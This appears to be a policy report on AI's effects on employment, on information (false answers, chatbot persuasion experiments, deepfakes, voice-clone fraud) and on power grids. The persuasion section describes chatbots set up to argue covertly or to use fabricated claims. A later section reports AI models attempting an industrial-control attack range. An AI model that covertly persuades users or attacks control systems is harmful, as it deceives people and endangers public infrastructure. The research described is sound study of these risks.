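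Larger losses may come in a recession. In Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Goldman economist Joseph Briggs points out that the share of Americans in routine jobs stayed stable when the economy grew and fell sharply in downturns. If AI follows that pattern, the calm labour market of 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen in a recession. Goldman's central forecast is that AI will eventually displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring will reduce employment by another 3%. The 9% figure assumes a 15% rise in productivity. In August 2025, Goldman's estimate under the same assumption was 6–7%.

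### Why employers' stated reasons are weak evidence

An employer that blames AI for layoffs may be telling the truth, but it may also be trying to please investors, who may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it is losing customers or hired too many people. An employer that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all, even if AI contributed to the layoffs.

Even an honest employer may struggle to name a single cause for job cuts. A company might cut staff to pay for AI equipment that does none of their work. Lichtenberg reports that in April Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, argued that companies were spending the money for workers' jobs on AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

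The firm's monthly counts swing too much to measure what AI can do. Employers attributed 38,579 announced job cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months, so the drop seems more likely to reflect changes in business conditions or in which explanation was fashionable.

In some studies, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI later rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). The count still includes the original announcement if the job comes back, but it omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how most of the effect on young Americans seems to have happened.

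A Labor Department survey found that 7.4 million American workers were displaced from 2023 through 2025. Goldman's figure of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI, which covers a slightly longer period, is less than 3% of that number. The small share is some reassurance about mass layoffs, but layoff figures don't include openings that employers never posted.

### How this differs from an attack

An employer that automates work usually acts legally to cut costs or improve service, and the worker's loss is a side effect, whereas a cyberattacker breaks the law and intends to harm the victim. Governments want productivity to improve, so they don't try to stop all automation in the way that security agencies can try to stop every cyberattack.

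AI produces real gains, but they often go to people other than those who lose jobs or wages. Customers may pay less, shareholders may earn more, and experienced staff may get more done. In South Korea, people in their fifties gained jobs in the same industries where young people lost them. Even if the total gains exceed the losses, the people who lose will not be compensated unless somebody arranges it.

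The harm is also gradual. A graduate who sends 80 applications without a reply cannot tell which vacancies AI removed, whereas a hospital knows when ransomware has locked its files. Most frontier AI laws leave out this kind of accumulative harm. Experts who rate inequality and unemployment alongside sudden disasters have no single event to picture. Qiao and colleagues recommend containing fast-spreading harms quickly, but using sustained monitoring and early adjustment for those that build up over time. That advice suits employment if the monitoring covers hiring as well as layoffs.

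### Policies for workers

**Layoff notices.** US law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. This gives workers time to look for jobs and local agencies time to offer help. It doesn't help people who might have been hired for jobs that employers never advertised. New York has added a question about automation to its notice form, but the answers have the same weakness as any other reason employers give for layoffs.

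Retraining programmes have had mixed results. A large randomised evaluation of US federal job programmes found that offering funded training did not raise earnings within 30 months. Programmes that train people for particular industries with unfilled jobs have done better. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials in which such programmes raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes mostly served low-paid workers, so a displaced accountant might benefit less.

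The Bank of Korea wants training to combine real work with guidance from experienced staff, and wants subsidies to reward training and experience instead of the number of people hired. That would address the lack of entry-level jobs, but the proposal has not been tested in a trial. The bank also favours making it cheaper for firms to replace staff, so that they take more chances on young recruits. One of its officials argues that this need not hurt older workers, but they would still have reason to worry, because displaced older workers in the United States take a long time to find new jobs.

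**Insurance.** Unemployment insurance supports people who have lost a job, but first-time jobseekers usually do not qualify. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. If a worker's pay falls from $48,000 to $40,000 a year, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $4,000 a year for a limited time.

The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging. An American programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below 50. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers estimated that the programme paid for itself. AI may displace people from different occupations than trade did, but older workers again seem to need the most help.

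Governments could tax automation or reduce taxes on employing people. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at only about 5% after its 2017 tax reform. This gap encourages firms to automate even when the productivity gain is small, and narrowing it would weaken that incentive. A special tax on AI would be harder to design, because the same subscription can replace one employee and help another, and there seems to be no good evidence yet from a country that has tried one.

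## Information: false answers, persuasion and impersonation

Information harms are harder to measure than job losses because governments count jobs every month, but nobody keeps a comparable record of false beliefs. False answers, deliberate persuasion and impersonation have different causes, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that experts place false information among the five most severe AI risks. Qiao and colleagues count it among those that have already caused harm. Measurements of that harm are much less consistent.

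### False answers from AI assistants

A language model builds an answer from patterns in its training data and from any documents it looks up. If the data are sparse or the documents are wrong, it can produce a false statement that reads as smoothly as a true one. A false answer usually harms the user who relies on it, although a false accusation harms the person it names. Developers have the most control because they can train a model to express uncertainty and can choose which sources it searches. Users can check the linked sources, but they save little time if they have to verify every answer.

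In an audit published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that counts poor sourcing as well as factual errors. Poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented or outdated details. The answers date from mid-2025 and developers have released much stronger models since, so the audit is a weak guide to error rates in late 2026.

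The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, ran newer tests between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the tests but gives no overall error rate. Popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. *The 2026 Midterms* (Finn, Bell and colleagues) found that AI tools tended to skew their answers towards national politics and could invent details when a question needed a nuanced reply. Chatbots may handle conspiracy theories better because famous ones have many published rebuttals, while a county election may have hardly any coverage.

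Local errors matter because voters use these tools. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey in which only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. But one in five voters planned to use it to research a race, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. A voter who gets the wrong polling date can lose their vote even if their political opinions don't change.

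Some false answers may also be caused deliberately. Groups on the American left and right now study what chatbots say about candidates, and an industry has emerged to advise campaigns on changing it. If someone plants misleading text where an assistant will find it, the resulting false answer looks to the user like an ordinary mistake.

### Persuasion in paid experiments

Large-scale persuasion starts when a campaign, company or government instructs a model to argue for its side. The model then has to reach people and hold their attention long enough to change what they think or do. When it misleads people, it harms them and, in a vote, everyone else who has to live with the result. Honest persuasion is a normal part of politics, so European rules for AI developers address harmful manipulation rather than persuasion in general.

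Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how well chatbots persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

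In the other study, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the following samples and effects.

| Experiment | Participants | Average shift after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points across the set-ups tested |
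| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points among opposition voters |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. It was 3.9 points on a 100-point scale of support, which does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters changed sides. Most would have become slightly less opposed to Harris and still voted for Trump.

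After a month, 36% to 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained in the British study. About a third remained in the American study, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Tailoring messages to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point to the average effect in the British study. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model without permission from any of the leading developers.

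The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the set-ups designed for maximum persuasion, the average was 22.1 claims, of which about 30%, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. The researchers estimated that such a set-up would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

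The inaccuracy seems to result from packing in so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries in the *Nature* study.

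Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged people to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments they raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that chatbots might influence an election more by getting sympathisers to vote than by converting opponents, though signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

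### Why the effects may not carry over to an election

The participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, a voter can close the window, and will also hear from the other side. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, d the immediate change in vote share among them, and p the fraction of that change that lasts until polling day. The effect on the overall result, E, is then:

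E = r × d × p

Suppose d is 10 percentage points and p is 0.4. If 1% of voters have such a conversation, the result moves by 0.04 points. Moving it by a full point would require conversations with a quarter of the electorate. Both figures hold only if no opponent is doing the same thing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic situation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had people use it for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions for eight weeks. One version looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They later assigned some participants who had used the ordinary version to a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

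Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the equivalent changes in support were 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion, which was within the margin of error, and 21 points for the open conversation.

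Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the effect on users who received the argument was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. The hidden messages were short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a passing remark is probably less convincing than a sustained argument.

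Users of the version with hidden persuasion were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch.

Velez and colleagues made some choices that favoured persuasion, such as picking an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Other choices may have limited it. For example, they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Their experiment is still better evidence about everyday chatbot use than the earlier studies, because it measured both how often persuasion reached people and how well it worked.

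In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of users who asked at least once could be much higher, because these are shares of conversations.

A campaign could instead pay to reach voters with its own chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that this would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the estimate depends on simulations, and the researchers found it difficult to see how a campaign would reach many voters this way.

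### Deepfakes in Ireland and the US midterms

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI. Days before Ireland's presidential election on 24 October 2025, a deepfake video imitating a news bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ, appeared to show the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Connolly denounced the video and Meta removed it from Facebook. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes.

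Connolly's victory does not prove that the video was harmless, because she was far enough ahead to lose some votes and still win. In a closer race, a fake withdrawal could change the result even if people believed it for only a day. It doesn't have to change anyone's politics, since supporters who think their candidate has withdrawn may stay at home. The best defence is a fast, credible correction. In 2025, Utah's lieutenant governor publicly warned voters about a fake image of election results that appeared before polls had closed (Route Fifty, *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025).

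American campaigns used AI openly, and on a much larger scale, in the November 2026 midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements by early September. By October the project had found 220, with more than $137 million spent on them. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a final figure of $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle.

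These totals are a poor measure of deception because they record what campaigns paid to promote the advertisements, and much of that money would presumably have gone to conventional advertisements if AI had not been available. Some of the content was also partly true. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a Republican video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The footage was fake, but the words came from social media posts he had written years earlier, and the video was labelled "AI-generated". Another advertisement showed the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

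Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the AI advertisements, and the party suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often, won his race. Javaid (2026) reported this under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one, because nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the advertisements. Campaigns could measure the effect by showing an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others.

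### Cloned voices and faces in fraud

A fraudster needs to deceive only one person, so the difficulty of reaching a mass audience offers little protection. The fraudster collects recordings of someone the victim trusts, uses AI to imitate that person, and invents an urgent reason to send money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

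The employee had reportedly been suspicious of the first message, but the video call removed the doubt. A familiar face or voice is no longer safe to treat as proof of identity. Calling back on a known number or requiring a second person to approve large payments offers better protection, because these checks work however convincing the imitation is. Banks can also delay an unusual transfer to give the victim time to reconsider.

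In its annual report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of about $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that Americans reported to the centre that year.

This is one of the few official figures for any harm in the information category, but it misses the many victims who never report a fraud or never realise that a voice was fake. It also includes frauds that used AI for something other than impersonation, and, as with cyberattacks, some of the criminals would have succeeded without AI.

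### Whether AI will destroy shared trust

The most pessimistic prediction is that cheap fakes will become so common that people stop agreeing on basic facts. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed the company's internal research, said in Xinhua that an information operation could now achieve "quality that was impossible in 2016 for super, super cheap".

Sceptics reply that falsehoods were already easy to produce. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that most people see little misinformation, and that those who seek it out already have more than they can read. In their view, demand and distribution limit how much misinformation people consume, so producing more will not greatly increase consumption.

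Events so far mostly support the sceptics on elections. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials had prepared for an "AI apocalypse" in 2024 that did not arrive. Even a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home had limited impact. Velez and colleagues had difficulty delivering hidden arguments, which also fits the view that distribution is a serious limit.

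AI can make distribution easier, though. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, using seven invented reporters. According to Ahmed, the writing was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish some of it. The operatives used AI to get past editors and reach the outlets' existing readers. Chatbots are also becoming a means of distribution, since a false statement in an AI search summary reaches people who weren't looking for it.

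Fakes can also reduce trust even if hardly anyone believes them. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British adults a political deepfake. It left many viewers uncertain rather than deceived, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. A guilty politician may also benefit from dismissing a genuine recording as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans. They found that false claims of misinformation helped politicians when the scandal came from a written report, but generally did not help when there was video.

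That last result is reassuring only while people still regard video as strong evidence, and the experiments took place before realistic AI video became common. Repeating the experiments every year would show whether people are becoming more willing to dismiss authentic recordings. The sceptics have the stronger case on elections so far, but it does not cover fraud, and a slow loss of trust could take years to appear in the data.

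### What labels, provenance marks and removal can do

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos in the United States did not disclose that AI had made or altered them. The country has no federal rule on AI in political advertising, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws.

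Labels are useful against fakes that depend on viewers thinking the footage is real, although criminals will not add them. Labels do much less against persuasion, because participants in the *Science* and *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds.

Provenance marks record where a file came from. In the Content Credentials system, a camera or editing program attaches a record of the file's origin and changes, then signs it with a secret digital key. Software can check the signature and detect later tampering. But the record is easy to lose, since taking a screenshot removes it. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID instead hide a pattern in the image or sound. The pattern can survive some editing, but it is there only if the developer of the AI tool chose to add it.

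A missing mark therefore does not show that a file is genuine, and most authentic recordings have no mark either. Provenance may be more useful for proving that something is real. If a broadcaster signed all its bulletins, for example, journalists and platforms could quickly establish that a fake withdrawal announcement did not come from its newsroom. Asking a chatbot whether a video is real is a poor substitute, given the Brennan Center's results.

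Platforms can remove a fake or stop recommending it, which limits how many people see it. They need to act quickly just before a vote, when a correction may not have time to reach everyone. Haugen points out that people can keep altering a post slightly until a version gets past the platform's rules. Platforms also need to judge which fakes to remove, because deleting all of them would take down political satire that few viewers would mistake for real footage. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes a satirical deepfake that showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of a well-known song.

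None of these measures would reveal a chatbot that quietly favours one side, because its conversations are private and contain no fake footage. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for a political shift in the answers. Auditors could compare thousands of answers across many topics, so they would be more likely than a single user to notice a broad bias.

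## The power grid: data centre demand, sudden load loss and attack

Grid operators meter electricity continuously and publish what they pay for generating capacity, so there is much better data on this category than on false beliefs or lost trust. AI can harm a grid in three ways. Data centres can need more power than the grid can comfortably supply, they can stop drawing power all at once, and an attacker or a faulty AI system can interfere with the equipment that controls supply. So far, only rising demand appears to have cost the public much money.

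### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators must produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. North American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls, and it rises when supply exceeds demand. Equipment disconnects itself if the frequency or voltage strays too far from normal, and this can worsen the imbalance until a whole region loses power.

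Operators handle small, sudden changes with plants and batteries that can adjust their output within seconds or minutes. They also need reserve capacity, which is generating capacity beyond the highest demand they expect, because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. A region that expects a peak of 100,000 megawatts (MW) and has 115,000 MW of capacity has a reserve margin of 15%.

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. According to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report*, PJM needs a reserve margin of 20% to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years.

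### Demand that arrives before supply

A data centre can be running within two or three years, while power stations and transmission lines usually take longer, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. If the data centre is ready first, the reserve margin shrinks and the price of capacity rises. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to customers, including households.

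In its 2026 forecast update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world electricity demand. Consumption at sites built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030.

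The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 3% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Data centres therefore accounted for about 1.7% of consumption and roughly 8% of the growth. Those shares are too small to strain supply worldwide, but data centres cluster in a few places, such as Northern Virginia, and can strain the grid there.

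The forecast could be too high or too low. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but a request to an agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make much faster growth before 2030 less likely, and a slump in AI investment would slow growth further.

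### What PJM pays for capacity

PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Customers pay separately for the electricity itself. The prices for 2025/26 and 2026/27 come from PJM (2025), the price for 2027/28 from PJM (2025), and the latest price from PJM (2026). The simulated prices come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

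| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Simulated price without the cap | Yearly cost to an example household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | n/a | $26 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | n/a | $246 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $300 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $304 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $297 |

The 2025/26 price applied to most of the region, but the areas around Baltimore and in Dominion's territory in Virginia paid $466.35 and $444.26.

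The last column assumes a household that uses 2.5 kilowatts when demand on the whole grid is highest. It also assumes that the household's supplier buys one kilowatt of capacity for each of those kilowatts, pays the auction price for all of it and passes on the full cost. The yearly cost C is then:

C = (P ÷ 1,000) × 2.5 × 365

P is the price per megawatt per day, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the price per kilowatt. At $325, the household pays about $297 a year, or $25 a month, compared with about $2 a month in 2024/25. The increase is smaller if the supplier owns power plants or signed long-term contracts before prices rose.

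PJM expected the increase from 2025/26 to 2026/27 to raise some customers' bills by 1.5–5%. The example household would pay $54 more a year, or $4.50 a month, which is within that range at 3% of a $150 monthly bill.

PJM agreed the price cap with federal regulators and the governors of its states. Without it, the example household would pay about $506 for 2028/29. But a low cap can discourage investment in new plants, and PJM turned away about 810 MW of capacity in the 2027/28 auction because the owners wanted more than the cap.

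The latest auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, with a reserve margin of 14.7%. PJM says this means smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. New and upgraded plants supplied only 525 MW, while forecast peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

The environmental group NRDC blames data centres for high prices in PJM's capacity auctions. Its *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load* puts the cost of the latest auction to consumers at $16.4 billion. That figure is the auction price multiplied by all the capacity PJM bought, but PJM points out that customers whose suppliers own power plants or have fixed contracts do not pay the auction price.

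PJM attributes the growth in its demand forecast largely to new large loads, mainly data centres, according to Power Magazine. Other critics put more of the blame on PJM. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association called it "mired in bureaucracy", and a Chicago consumer group blamed both data centres and the slow queue for connecting new power plants, Utility Dive reported.

The best-known estimate comes from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. In 2025 it calculated that, without existing and forecast data centres, the 2025/26 auction would have cost $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion. By that measure, data centres accounted for 63% of the cost.

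The other causes together may account for more than 37% of the cost. When capacity is scarce, a small change in supply or demand can change the price a lot, so building more plants might also have removed a large part of the cost. Critics of data centres and critics of PJM can therefore both be right. The closure of old plants and stricter rules for rating plant reliability also helped to raise the price that year.

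AI's share is smaller than the data centres' share, because data centres also store files, stream video and run business software. There appears to be no reliable public figure that separates AI's effect on PJM's prices from the effect of these other uses. The auctions also depend on forecasts, so customers may already be paying for capacity to serve data centres that will never be built.

### The Virginia load loss of July 2024

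A grid can also have too little demand. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid without warning. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), explains how it happened. NERC writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids.

At about 7 pm, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line almost immediately, then reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. This is normal practice because many faults are brief, but this one was permanent. The equipment at each end of the line tried three times, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to 25–40% of normal.

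Data centres have backup systems, usually batteries, that take over as soon as the voltage drops. After a single dip, many of these systems return to grid power almost at once. But some data centres also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, the site switches to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

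The lost load was spread across about 60 connection points, each between 2 and 85 MW, according to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*. None was large enough to cause much trouble alone, but together they mattered because they experienced the same dips and many had similar settings.

The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. There was no serious damage, but operators had not expected the loss of load. They have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but NERC said this was more like a large nuclear plant starting up immediately and unexpectedly (Energy Connects, *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*).

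The utility's equipment cleared the faults and the data centres' equipment protected their servers, both as designed.

### A larger repeat and NERC's response

A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. A 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia failed mechanically, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures.

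This was the largest such loss in PJM's history, about two and a half times the 2024 loss and nearly 4% of the power PJM was supplying at the time. PJM reduced generation and restored its balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows. The second wave is worrying, however, because it shows that a loss of load at one group of data centres can trigger a loss at another.

In May, before the July event, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar sites. The alert lists seven "essential actions". For example, planners should collect the settings of each site's backup system and simulate how it would respond to a fault. Transmission owners should test new sites, if possible at voltages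 10% above and below normal, and install devices that record disturbances.

Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert does not require them to take the actions. The alert did not go to the data centres, which are not yet subject to NERC's standards. NERC is working to register sites of 20 MW or more that connect at high voltage, so that it can set binding rules for them.

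On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) schedules board approval for December. But PJM says these first standards will not require data centres to stay connected during a brief disturbance (to "ride through" a fault). That requirement, the most relevant to the Virginia events, should follow in 2027.

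PJM has dealt with this problem before, with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines to keep the plants connected. Changing a data centre's settings may be harder, because its owner wants to protect expensive servers and gains little directly from a steadier grid.

AI data centres can also disturb the grid when there is no fault. The IEA reports that their servers' power use repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. For a 200 MW site, that would be a change of more than 100 MW unless batteries smooth it out.

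### Attacks and errors in control systems

To cause an outage deliberately, an attacker usually has to get from an office network into the industrial control system that operates physical equipment, then understand the equipment well enough to misuse it. AISI built a cyber range to test this called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

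OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview both failed to complete the range. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

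With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the network, as in the Zero Energy test, and the model started with access to it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a real power company, which may also have physical safety devices and staff who can operate equipment by hand. More general tests of hacking ability have since produced much stronger results, so a 2026 model released after May might do better on Cooling Tower.

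There appears to be no public record of a power outage caused with AI's help. Hackers have caused outages without it. In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In the Swiss cases of late 2026, AI agents got into the systems of two critical infrastructure operators but did not cause major disruption.

Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has targeted industrial controllers in US water and energy systems, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The group connects to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's own software, so it needs no exploit, and it has altered the data that operators see on their screens. The same article describes attackers who probably used AI to help write a new backdoor, a hidden way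 into a system.

As the article's title suggests, a lack of specialist knowledge still limits what attackers can do. AI could help them overcome this by explaining how a plant works. As with other networks, operators can reduce the risk by taking controllers off the public internet.

A mistake could also cause an outage. An AI agent that an operator has allowed to change equipment settings might misread the situation, or software that manages many data centres might shut them down together, with much the same effect as the Virginia events. Requiring a person to approve risky changes and limiting how quickly a site can reduce its demand would help in both cases. The grid survived a loss of 3,800 MW, so a mistake would probably have to trigger a larger loss, or happen when the grid was already under strain, to cause a widespread blackout.

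### Connection rules in the United States

The United States has no single federal rule for connecting large loads. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed FERC to consider one for loads above 20 MW. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. FERC's chairman argued that separate orders would bring reform faster. The orders themselves did not change any existing terms of service, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

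The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs, and rules that data centres should bring their own generating capacity.

FERC has already rejected most of a stricter PJM plan, which would have cut power to large loads during shortages if they had not arranged matching new generation. It did so on 9 October because the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). RTO Insider reported that FERC had also denied a complaint by PJM's market monitor that sought to establish PJM's authority to reject large loads. The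 operator responsible for the grid's reliability therefore has limited power over how fast demand grows.

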